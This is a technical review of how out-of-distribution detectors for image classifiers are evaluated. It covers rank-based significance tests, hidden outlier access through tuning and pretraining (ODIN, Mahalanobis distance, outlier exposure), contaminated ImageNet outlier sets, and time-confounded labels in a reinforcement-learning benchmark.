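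Researchers often prefer tests based on ranks, because one extreme dataset can dominate an average. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of those that favour each method. For these eleven pairs, the sums are 46 for the Mahalanobis distance and 20 for Relation. If neither method had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues report using the Mann-Whitney test for most of their comparisons. It is also based on ranks, but it treats the two sets of results as independent. A paired test is more suitable here, because both methods are tested on the same datasets.

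The sign test is simpler still and counts only wins. If two methods were equally likely to win on each pair, a result at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur 2% of the time. By this test, ODIN's 13 to 3 advantage over the Mahalanobis distance with little training data would be significant, but the Mahalanobis distance's 12 to 4 advantage with full data would not. Both calculations assume 16 independent pairs, but the experiment had only three ID datasets. All six pairs with house numbers as ID data used the same classifiers, and ODIN won all six in the small-data experiment.

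For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks all of them on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A common follow-up, the Nemenyi test, gives the smallest significant difference between two average ranks. For $k$ methods on $J$ datasets it is

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6J}},$$

where $q$ depends on $k$ and the significance level. With 14 methods and 57 datasets, as in ADBench, two average ranks have to differ by 2.6 places at the 5% level. With the six outlier datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for CIFAR-10, they would have to differ by 8.1 places out of a possible 13. A benchmark of that size can separate good methods from very poor ones, but it has little chance of establishing which of two good methods is better in general.

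## Where do outliers enter methods that claim to use none?

Outliers can raise a detector's AUROC even if its formula needs only in-distribution (ID) data. Researchers have to choose the detector's settings, when to stop training and which network to start from, and they often make these choices with access to outliers.

| Outlier access | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fit the detector and choose every setting on ID data | Softmax confidence from a classifier trained from scratch |
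| Tuning | Use outliers to choose settings, a stopping point or a variant of the method | ODIN, in its original form |
| Training | Train the network on auxiliary outliers | Outlier exposure |
| Pretraining | Start from a network that has already seen the classes of the test outliers | A CIFAR-100 detector built on an ImageNet model |

A detector can have several kinds of access to outliers at once. How much that access helps also depends on how closely the outliers resemble those in the test. A thousand images from the same source as the test outliers may help more in tuning than a million unrelated images would in training.

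If one detector has access to outliers and another doesn't, the difference between their AUROCs combines the effect of the method with the effect of the access, and readers can't separate the two using a benchmark table. Two well-known detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, show how large the effect of access can be.

### ODIN's two settings

Liang and colleagues built ODIN by making two changes to softmax confidence. The first divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

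$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

The second alters the image. ODIN computes how $\log S$ changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right).$$

The network then processes the altered image, and the anomaly score is $-S(\tilde x;T)$.

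ID images tend to have a wider average gap between the largest logit and the others, and this average determines the ranking at high temperatures. At lower temperatures, the spread of those gaps also affects the ranking and makes detection harder. For example, a picture of a dog has a logit for "cat" close to the one for "dog" and a logit for "truck" far below it. Such uneven gaps are more common among ID images, and they lower the confidence assigned to those images.

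The alteration helps because, to first order, it raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. ID images tend to have larger gradients, so their confidence rises more. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

Neither step needs outliers to run, but Liang and colleagues used outliers to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination that missed the fewest of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, and tested on the remaining images from the same dataset. The chosen settings differed between datasets. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for random noise, although a detector in use can have only one temperature.

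Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appears unimportant, because settings tuned on one source mostly worked on others. On their first network, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning ODIN on any of six sources gave the same settings, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, so it missed 7.5% of resized Tiny ImageNet pictures in all six cases. Tuning on the seventh source, cropped pictures of scenes from LSUN, gave $\varepsilon = 0$, and ODIN then missed 14.9% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures.

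The choice of tuning source mattered more on a second network, a Wide ResNet. Softmax confidence missed 35.0% of the cropped LSUN pictures, and ODIN missed 21.8% after tuning on that source. After tuning on other sources, ODIN missed between 28.1% and 31.3%, so at most about half of the improvement remained.

### Layer weights for the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance in its plain form uses only the last feature layer and needs no outliers. Lee and colleagues added two parts that do have settings. They compute a distance $s_\ell$ at several layers of the network and combine them,

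$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, s_\ell(x),$$

and they alter each image slightly, as in ODIN, but to reduce its distance to the closest class. They learned the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to separate ID images from outliers. The outliers came from the same source as those in the test, with 1,000 images from each dataset in the tuning set. The full method is thus a small supervised outlier detector that takes the distances as its inputs.

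In the earlier test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the full method, tuned with outliers from the test source, raised the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 54.5% to 96.4%. Lee and colleagues also tuned it with adversarial images in place of outliers. These are ID images altered slightly to make the classifier err, so they can be made from ID data alone. The detection rate was then 75.8%, so about half of the 42-point improvement depended on outliers from the test source.

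On CIFAR-100, the effect varied with the network. The table gives AUROCs in %.

| Network and outliers | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, house numbers | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| ResNet, LSUN | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |
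| DenseNet, house numbers | 93.8 | 88.2 | 97.2 | 91.8 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 85.5 | 85.7 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance beats ODIN in every row when both have the same access to outliers. On the ResNet with LSUN as outliers, it leads by 12.6 points when both methods can use outliers and by 0.4 when neither can. If only ODIN can use them, ODIN wins by 3.3 points on that pair and by 9.5 on house numbers. Comparing an outlier-free Mahalanobis distance with a published ODIN result that used outliers would therefore reverse the ranking found when both have the same access.

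Tuning on a poor substitute can also make detection worse. On the ResNet with house numbers as outliers, plain softmax confidence has an AUROC of 79.5%, compared with 72.0% for ODIN tuned on adversarial images.

### The best of twenty settings

Some of the apparent gain from tuning can be measurement error. Suppose a detector has 20 equally good settings, and a researcher measures the AUROC of each with an independent standard error of 0.007, the value found earlier for an AUROC of 0.90 with 1,000 inputs in each class. The largest of 20 normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the setting with the highest measured AUROC looks about $1.87 \times 0.007 = 0.013$ better than it is.

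This overestimates the effect in most experiments, because the researcher usually tests all the settings on the same images. The 20 AUROCs then share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which setting wins. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected bias is

$$1.87 \times 0.007 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.80 reduces it to about 0.006, and one of 0.95 to about 0.003.

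Real differences between the settings make the problem larger. Suppose the true AUROCs of the 20 settings on one outlier source have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the measurement errors are independent as before. The winner's measured AUROC is then about 0.040 higher than the average setting's. On average, 0.004 of this is measurement error and 0.035 is a real advantage against that source. Choosing the setting on some images and testing it on others from the same source, as Liang and colleagues did, removes only the 0.004. The 0.035 remains in the reported AUROC, even though someone without those outliers couldn't have known which setting to pick. If a setting's success against one source doesn't predict its success against another, this advantage disappears when the outliers change.

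Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained more than 35,000 models for *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection* and concluded that deep detectors are so sensitive to their settings that users cannot avoid the choice. They proposed combining models with many different settings instead of picking one. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021), Ma and colleagues tested seven ways to choose among 297 models without labels and found none of them practically useful. The chosen models did only about as well as a good standard detector with random settings.

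### Replacing ODIN's tuning outliers

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for outliers from both of ODIN's settings. Their starting point is that a classifier's output implicitly assumes that the input is ID. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption,

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}.$$

An outlier might have a probability of only 0.10 of being in-distribution (ID), and of 0.09 of being both ID and a cat. The classifier reports "cat" with a confidence of 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. The numerator, 0.09, would be a much better guide to whether the input is an outlier.

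To encourage a network to learn the two parts separately, Hsu and colleagues compute each logit as a quotient, $f_k(x) = h_k(x)/g(x)$. The network computes the divisor $g(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the image's features, so it acts as a separate temperature for each image. In the version they use most, $h_k(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned vector for class $k$. The anomaly score is $-\max_k h_k(x)$.

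During training, the network can reduce its loss by raising $h_k$ for the correct class or by lowering $g$. Hsu and colleagues expect it to raise $h_k$ for typical images, where this is easy, and to lower $g$ for unusual ones. They say this tends to happen but is not guaranteed, because the network cannot learn from ID data what an outlier looks like.

They alter the images using whichever of six values of $\varepsilon$ gives ID validation images the highest total confidence, and they use the same value for every outlier dataset. This rule relies on Liang and colleagues' finding that alterations raise confidence more for ID images than for outliers.

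The table compares the result with the earlier methods on DenseNets (AUROC in %). Tiny ImageNet and LSUN are the resized versions.

| ID data | Outliers | ODIN, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, no outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 98.5 | 98.8 | 90.1 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.2 | 99.3 | 92.9 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
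| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.5 | 98.1 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 85.2 | 97.4 | 91.1 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.5 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.8 | 97.2 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 95.9 |

Generalized ODIN beats the tuned Mahalanobis distance on five of the six pairs, but four of those wins are on the resized datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 excludes as too easy. On two CIFAR-100 pairs, plain ODIN also seems to do better without outliers for tuning than with them, probably because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned results from Lee and colleagues, who had trained different networks. For the first of those pairs, Lee and colleagues found 85.2% for tuned ODIN, whereas Liang and colleagues had reported 90.7% on their own DenseNet.

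The new structure requires retraining the classifier, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered the DenseNet's classification accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%. It also didn't help on a harder test, which used photographs from 173 classes of a larger dataset as ID data and photographs from its other 172 classes as outliers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75.1% there, compared with 69.8% for Generalized ODIN and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis distance.

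Some outlier access still remained. Hsu and colleagues chose the cosine version for their main comparison because it was the most robust of the three they had tested on outliers. In their outlier-free version of ODIN, they fixed the temperature at 1,000 because Liang and colleagues had found, also using outliers, that large values work well. Tajwar and colleagues used the same temperature in their outlier-free experiments. A single choice among three versions, or a default that has worked on many datasets, probably adds little bias. But almost no published detector is entirely independent of outliers, since researchers tend to publish the designs that did well on them.

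### Tuning on one outlier source and testing on another

If tuning outliers are unavoidable, a test can at least use a different source. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure with three datasets, which they call OD-test:

1. Train the underlying model on ID data only.
2. Use other ID images and one outlier dataset to choose the detector's settings and threshold.
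3. Measure its accuracy on new ID images and a second outlier dataset, with equal weight on the two classes.

They repeated this for every suitable combination of datasets and averaged the results. Seven image collections and two kinds of random noise gave 308 triplets. For comparison, they ran the conventional test, which uses the same outlier source in steps 2 and 3, on all 46 suitable pairs.

One of the methods was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the ID data from a single outlier dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the conventional test but 68% in OD-test, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned to distinguish two particular datasets. In general, the more a method could adapt to the tuning outliers, the more the conventional test overstated its performance. ODIN performed best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

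These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs. AUROC might have fallen less, because accuracy depends on a threshold, and a threshold chosen for one outlier source may work badly for another. For softmax confidence, the threshold is the only thing chosen in step 2, so changing the tuning outliers can't affect its AUROC. It can affect the AUROC of the classifier trained on outliers, because that classifier's whole score depends on them. The 308 triplets reuse the same nine sources, so they provide much less evidence than 308 independent comparisons would.

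OD-test prevents researchers from tuning on the test source, but the result still depends on which other source they tune on. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD. The detectors' FPR95 varied so much with the tuning dataset that their ranking could change.

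### Held-out classes as substitutes

Mondal and colleagues propose using some of the training data as outliers for tuning. For CIFAR-10, they remove one to five randomly chosen classes, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as outliers. They do this ten times for each number of removed classes, which takes 50 networks. They then use an automatic search to find the detector settings with the highest average AUROC across the networks that omit the same number of classes, and apply the best settings to the original network, trained on all ten classes.

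Mondal and colleagues compare this with two substitutes that are easier to produce, images of Gaussian noise and adversarial images. The five detectors all work on a late layer of the network. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, has one setting, as do ASH and the nearest-neighbour score. VRA and PLF reshape the activations with more flexible functions that have three and seven settings, respectively. The table gives the average AUROC (in %) over six outlier datasets, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, calculated from their reported results.

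| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

The tuning data changes the ranking considerably. PLF ranks last of the five when tuned on noise and second when tuned on adversarial images or held-out classes, while ASH moves the other way, from second to last. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changes, since its one setting has little effect here. The detectors with the most settings lose the most when tuned on noise, as in OD-test.

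Holding out classes clearly beats noise for the flexible detectors, but its advantage over adversarial images is only one or two points. For the simpler detectors, it is often no better than the cheap substitutes. Across three networks trained on ImageNet data, with five outlier datasets each, it gave ASH the highest AUROC in none of the 15 comparisons and the nearest-neighbour score in five. For PLF, it was best in 12 of the 15. (The text credits it with all five datasets for PLF on the larger ImageNet-1K network, but the reported AUROCs show three.)

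Counting wins can also mislead because it ignores their margins. On CIFAR-10, held-out classes were best for the nearest-neighbour score on all six outlier datasets, but by only 0.05 to 0.07 points.

Mondal and colleagues also compare their results with those of detectors that OpenOOD tuned on real outliers, and call the two generally comparable. That is fair for near outliers. On the two ImageNet datasets, tuning on held-out classes gave a higher AUROC for near outliers in eight of ten comparisons, but a lower one for far outliers in all ten, by as much as 3.4 points for PLF on ImageNet-1K. A likely reason is that a held-out class comes from the same collection of photographs and is therefore itself a near outlier, so the search still favours settings that suit near outliers. OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of its far test outliers.

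It is also hard to choose how many classes to hold out, or how strong to make the noise. Mondal and colleagues choose the value at which the tuned detector does best on newly drawn substitute outliers. This could favour substitutes that are easy to detect over those that resemble real outliers. In their ImageNet tests, though, the number of held-out classes mostly had little effect on AUROC.

The method also needs labeled classes to hold out, so a factory with a single class of normal products can't use it. And it requires training many networks, which Mondal and colleagues acknowledge could take too much compute for large language models.

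### Outliers in training and pretraining

Other methods use outliers openly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train detectors on an auxiliary collection of outliers so that they learn to detect kinds they haven't seen. For a classifier with $K$ classes, one can do this by adding a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[-\frac1K\sum_k \log p(k \mid x)\right].$$

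The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to give low-confidence predictions on the auxiliary images. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to classifying ID images correctly. Softmax confidence then works as a detector without further change. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the method significantly improved detection for images and text. They also used it to mitigate the failure of density models on house numbers.

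*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) distinguishes two ways of using auxiliary outlier images. One adds them to a method designed for normal data alone, and the other trains a standard classifier to tell them from normal data. The results cast doubt on the assumption that image anomaly detection needs specialised unsupervised methods. If a standard classifier with auxiliary outliers can compete with an elaborate method that has none, much of the difference between published detectors may come from their data.

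The same paper finds that exposure does not solve the problem when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are very subtle. Random natural images were not very informative on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured products. This is unsurprising, since a scratched product looks far more like an intact one than like a random photograph.

Pretraining can introduce outliers less visibly. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* describes both pretraining and outlier exposure as ways to use large auxiliary image collections. A paper may truthfully report that its detector used no outliers in training or tuning, even though the network was pretrained on images from the test outliers' classes.

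*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) showed how much large-scale pretraining can help. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, it raised the best AUROC from about 85% to over 96% by using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. That collection has about 21,000 classes, including everyday animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the networks had already been trained on the kinds of objects used as outliers.

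The increase has at least two possible explanations. Pretraining on so many images may produce features that help with any outlier, or it may help mainly with classes the network has already seen. One could separate the two by removing the test outliers' classes from the pretraining data, retraining, and comparing the AUROCs. This takes a lot of computation even for ImageNet-21k. It is much harder for a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles or scenes are unlikely to be new to such a model.

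Vision-language models also allow outlier access without any outlier images. CLIP can compare an image with a written phrase, so Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the outlier classes and measured whether an image matched those names better than the ID names. The word "truck" gives a detector information about the outlier distribution, even if the detector is never shown a truck during the experiment.

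### When outlier access is realistic

Many users have outliers. A factory may keep photographs of past defects, and a bank has records of known fraud. Anyone can generate noise or download unrelated photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue for outlier exposure because varied images and text are available in enormous quantities. A comparison that excludes all such data may lead users to reject the detector that would work best in practice. It would also favour methods with few settings, whose main advantage may be that they perform almost as well untuned.

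Mondal and colleagues object that realistic outliers can be sensitive, or costly or impossible to collect, and that even a good sample may not cover the outliers the detector will be used on. Shafaei and colleagues take a middle position, recommending tuning on the most varied outliers available, but with a method that is unlikely to overfit to them.

The right choice among these depends on how closely the available outliers resemble future ones. If a machine keeps producing the same three defects, it is sensible to train a detector on last year's examples and fair to test it on new examples of those defects. If the detector is meant to catch a kind of defect nobody has seen before, it has to be tested on a kind that was not used in tuning, training or pretraining. In either case, competing detectors should have the same access to outliers.

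## Do the test outliers measure what the comparison claims?

Labels can make a comparison wrong even when every detector has the same access to outliers. Researchers usually label a test image by its source, regardless of what it shows. This is risky when the in-distribution (ID) data are ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph.

### ImageNet objects among the outliers

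Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked twelve outlier test sets used with ImageNet-1K. They looked at 400 random images from each set and counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

Sometimes a whole class in an outlier test set overlaps with an inlier class. The Places set includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class, and the largest group in the Species set is fungi, which largely coincides with the class "mushroom". In other cases the class is an outlier, but the picture also includes an object from an inlier class. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and pictures in the "striped" class of Textures often show the stripes of a zebra.

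Such images limit the AUROC that even a perfect detector can expect. Suppose a share $c$ of the labeled outliers are really ID inputs, typical of the ID data. A perfect detector ranks every real outlier above every ID input, but a mislabeled image outscores a random ID image only half the time. The expected AUROC is therefore

$$(1-c)\times 1 + c \times \tfrac12 = 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

| Outlier set | Images with ID objects | Perfect detector's AUROC |
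|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

With 400 images per set, the shares have a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses two sets of near outliers for ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO. NINCO is a clean set that Bitterwolf and colleagues made. If OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, a perfect detector would have an average AUROC of 89.6% over the two sets. Zhang and colleagues reported a best average of 82.2%, so wrong labels could account for more than half of the gap between that result and 100%.

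The formula is only a guide, because mislabeled images may not be typical of ID data. An ImageNet object at the edge of a strange scene could easily score as more anomalous than most ID photographs. If $A$ is a detector's AUROC on the real outliers and $B$ its AUROC on the mislabeled images, the measured value is

$$(1-c)A + cB.$$

Contamination can reverse the order of detectors, because a detector that recognises more of the ID objects will have a lower $B$. If $B$ were 0.5 for every detector, contamination would shrink the differences between them without changing their order. If 40% of the outliers are mislabeled, a strong detector with $A = 0.95$ and $B = 0.50$ has a measured AUROC of 0.77, while a weaker one with $A = 0.90$ and $B = 0.70$ has 0.82.

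Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of test outliers on which the better classifier scores worse. A vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road in one picture and oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox. Because its softmax confidence was high, the detector passed both pictures, which counted as two misses. The weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole and classified the second picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector flagged both.

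They also measured how many outliers the transformer's detectors missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, before and after removing the mislabeled images. (They count ID images as positives, so the rates here are converted.) On Species, cleaning reduced the miss rate by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on all four sets they show, so the wrong labels distorted the comparison as well as making both detectors look worse. Over 85% of the Species "outliers" that one strong detector missed contained ID objects.

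To make NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and kept 64 classes of outliers. They displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses next to each image to help them remember the 1,000 ID classes. Seeing these guesses may have made them more likely to notice the objects that such a network recognises, which would slightly favour similar networks in later tests.

Even careful inspectors have to interpret class names when deciding what counts as an outlier. One ImageNet class is called "orangutan" but also carries the Latin name of the Bornean species, which leaves it unclear whether the class includes Sumatran orangutans, so the inspectors excluded them from the outliers. They accepted the northern elephant seal as an outlier because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears.

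Clean labels don't make the outliers easy to detect. The best combination tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the donuts. Networks often confuse the fur seals with sea lions and the donuts with bagels. A similar network trained on more classes recognised the fur seals in 92% of the pictures, so the pictures contain the information needed to identify them.

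Researchers still use contaminated outlier sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) praises NINCO for its manual checks but also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although about a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O contain ID objects. ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, a criterion meant to select difficult outliers. This criterion probably also selected images with ID objects, since a classifier should be confident about those.

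### Outliers from a different collection

Even correctly labelled outliers usually come from a different collection of images, so they may differ from the ID data in resolution, framing or style as well as in what they show. A detector can get a high AUROC by responding to resolution, framing or style instead of content. Zhang and colleagues excluded two datasets because of resizing artifacts, which are one such difference. Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes how the images look but not their correct labels, as when sketches replace photographs.

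Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built an outlier set with as little covariate shift as possible. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-1K classes, so the same process produced both groups. They removed classes that contain an ID class or fall within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed all living things, whose ImageNet categories are inconsistent, and classes that look like an ID class, such as the viola, which is hard to tell from a violin without comparing sizes.

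They then tested nine scores on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table compares the average AUROCs (in %) with those for OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different source. ViM combines features with logits.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 85.8 | 80.7 |
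| Softmax confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH ranks first on OpenImage-O, where it leads softmax confidence by 5.5 points, but sixth on ImageNet-OOD, where no score leads softmax confidence by more than 0.9 points. Contamination of OpenImage-O with ID objects can't explain this, because only about 5% of its images contain them. Those images would also tend to lower AUROC on OpenImage-O, yet every score has a higher AUROC there than on ImageNet-OOD.

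ImageNet-OOD may be harder, which would bring the AUROCs of good scores closer together. Yang and colleagues tested a related possibility using ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They used a network trained on other photographs to measure each image's distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image, then compared groups of images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still had significantly higher AUROCs on renditions of familiar objects than on photographs of new ones, so these scores respond to style more strongly than distance alone would predict.

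Another test used sketches of ImageNet objects as in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD photographs as outliers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 46.4%, energy 39.9%, ViM 31.8% and the nearest-neighbour score 26.3%. All nine scores had AUROCs below 50%, so each tended to rank a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. A detector meant to find new classes would raise many false alarms if users sent it sketches of known objects.

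A much smaller change can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. By the ViM score, the original was more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version was more normal than only 62%. This is a single image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also ran a null test, in which a sound measurement should give an AUROC of 0.5. They computed the scores on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about ImageNet and so had no basis for treating any image as ID. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 0.5. With corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs as outliers, however, the scores tended to rank blurred images as more anomalous than clean ones and noisy images as less anomalous. Blur and noise change simple properties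 of an image that affect even a random network's output. The failed null test doesn't prove that a trained detector relies on the same properties, but it means that an AUROC above 0.5 on those images needn't come from anything the network learned.

### Labels for a disturbance that never happened

Time can be a shortcut too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors that monitor a control program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program lands a simulated spacecraft in runs of up to 500 steps. A disturbance, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, begins at step 166. The detector, fitted to 30 undisturbed runs, gives every step an anomaly score. The simplest comparison treats the steps from 166 onwards as outliers and the earlier steps as ID.

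But a landing changes over time even when nothing goes wrong, because the craft starts high up and ends near the ground. Mittag and colleagues therefore applied the same labels to undisturbed runs. A detector that responds only to disturbances should have an AUROC of about 0.5 in this null test. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart (their Lyapunov divergence), had an AUROC of 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.87). Of the other seven, five were between 0.63 and 0.68 and two were below 0.5.

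They correct this by comparing scores from the same time steps. For every disturbed run, they make an undisturbed run with the same random seed. The scores from step 166 onwards in the disturbed run are the positives, and the scores from the same steps in the undisturbed run are the negatives. For example, a detector whose score is the step number has an uncorrected AUROC of 1, because every later step has a higher number, but a matched-time AUROC of 0.5, because both groups contain the same numbers.

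The table compares the Lyapunov detector with PEDM, which predicts the craft's next state from its current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. The last two columns are averages over nine kinds of disturbance.

| Detector | Undisturbed runs | Disturbed runs, uncorrected | Disturbed runs, matched-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.675 | 0.935 | 0.874 |

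Without the correction, the two detectors look almost equally good. With it, one is close to useless.

Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler adjustment as a diagnostic: they subtract the null AUROC from the uncorrected one and add 0.5. Applied to the averages, this gives PEDM about 0.76, well below its matched-time result. The adjustment penalizes PEDM too heavily because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so even perfect detection would score only 1 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.825.

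Even with matching by time, the disturbed craft may eventually be in a completely different position from the undisturbed one, because a stuck engine changes the flight. The AUROC then measures how well the detector detects both the fault and its consequences. The results also come from a single simulated task, with 20 disturbed runs for each kind of disturbance.

The matched-time AUROC also doesn't measure how soon an alarm comes. PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, but it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to undisturbed validation data, and few disturbed steps scored above that early on.

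### Uncertainty about labels

Even with correct labels and no shortcuts, a score may not measure whether an input is an outlier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no score computed from an ordinary classifier measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax confidence instead measures uncertainty about which known label is right, and feature distances measure how unusual the learned features are.

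A network trained to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy, but when dogs were the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. The classification task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so cats and dogs largely overlapped in the network's feature space.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error on ImageNet comes from such overlap. They trained a linear classifier to tell ID images from outliers using the same features the detectors use, and tested it on new examples. Even this classifier, which they call an oracle, couldn't fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD. They describe its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is too strong, since a nonlinear function might separate the features better, but the oracle's errors show how hard the task is even with labeled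 outliers.

Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose which combinations of features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 points on average. But for one vision transformer, the combinations that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer without outliers couldn't have known which to keep.

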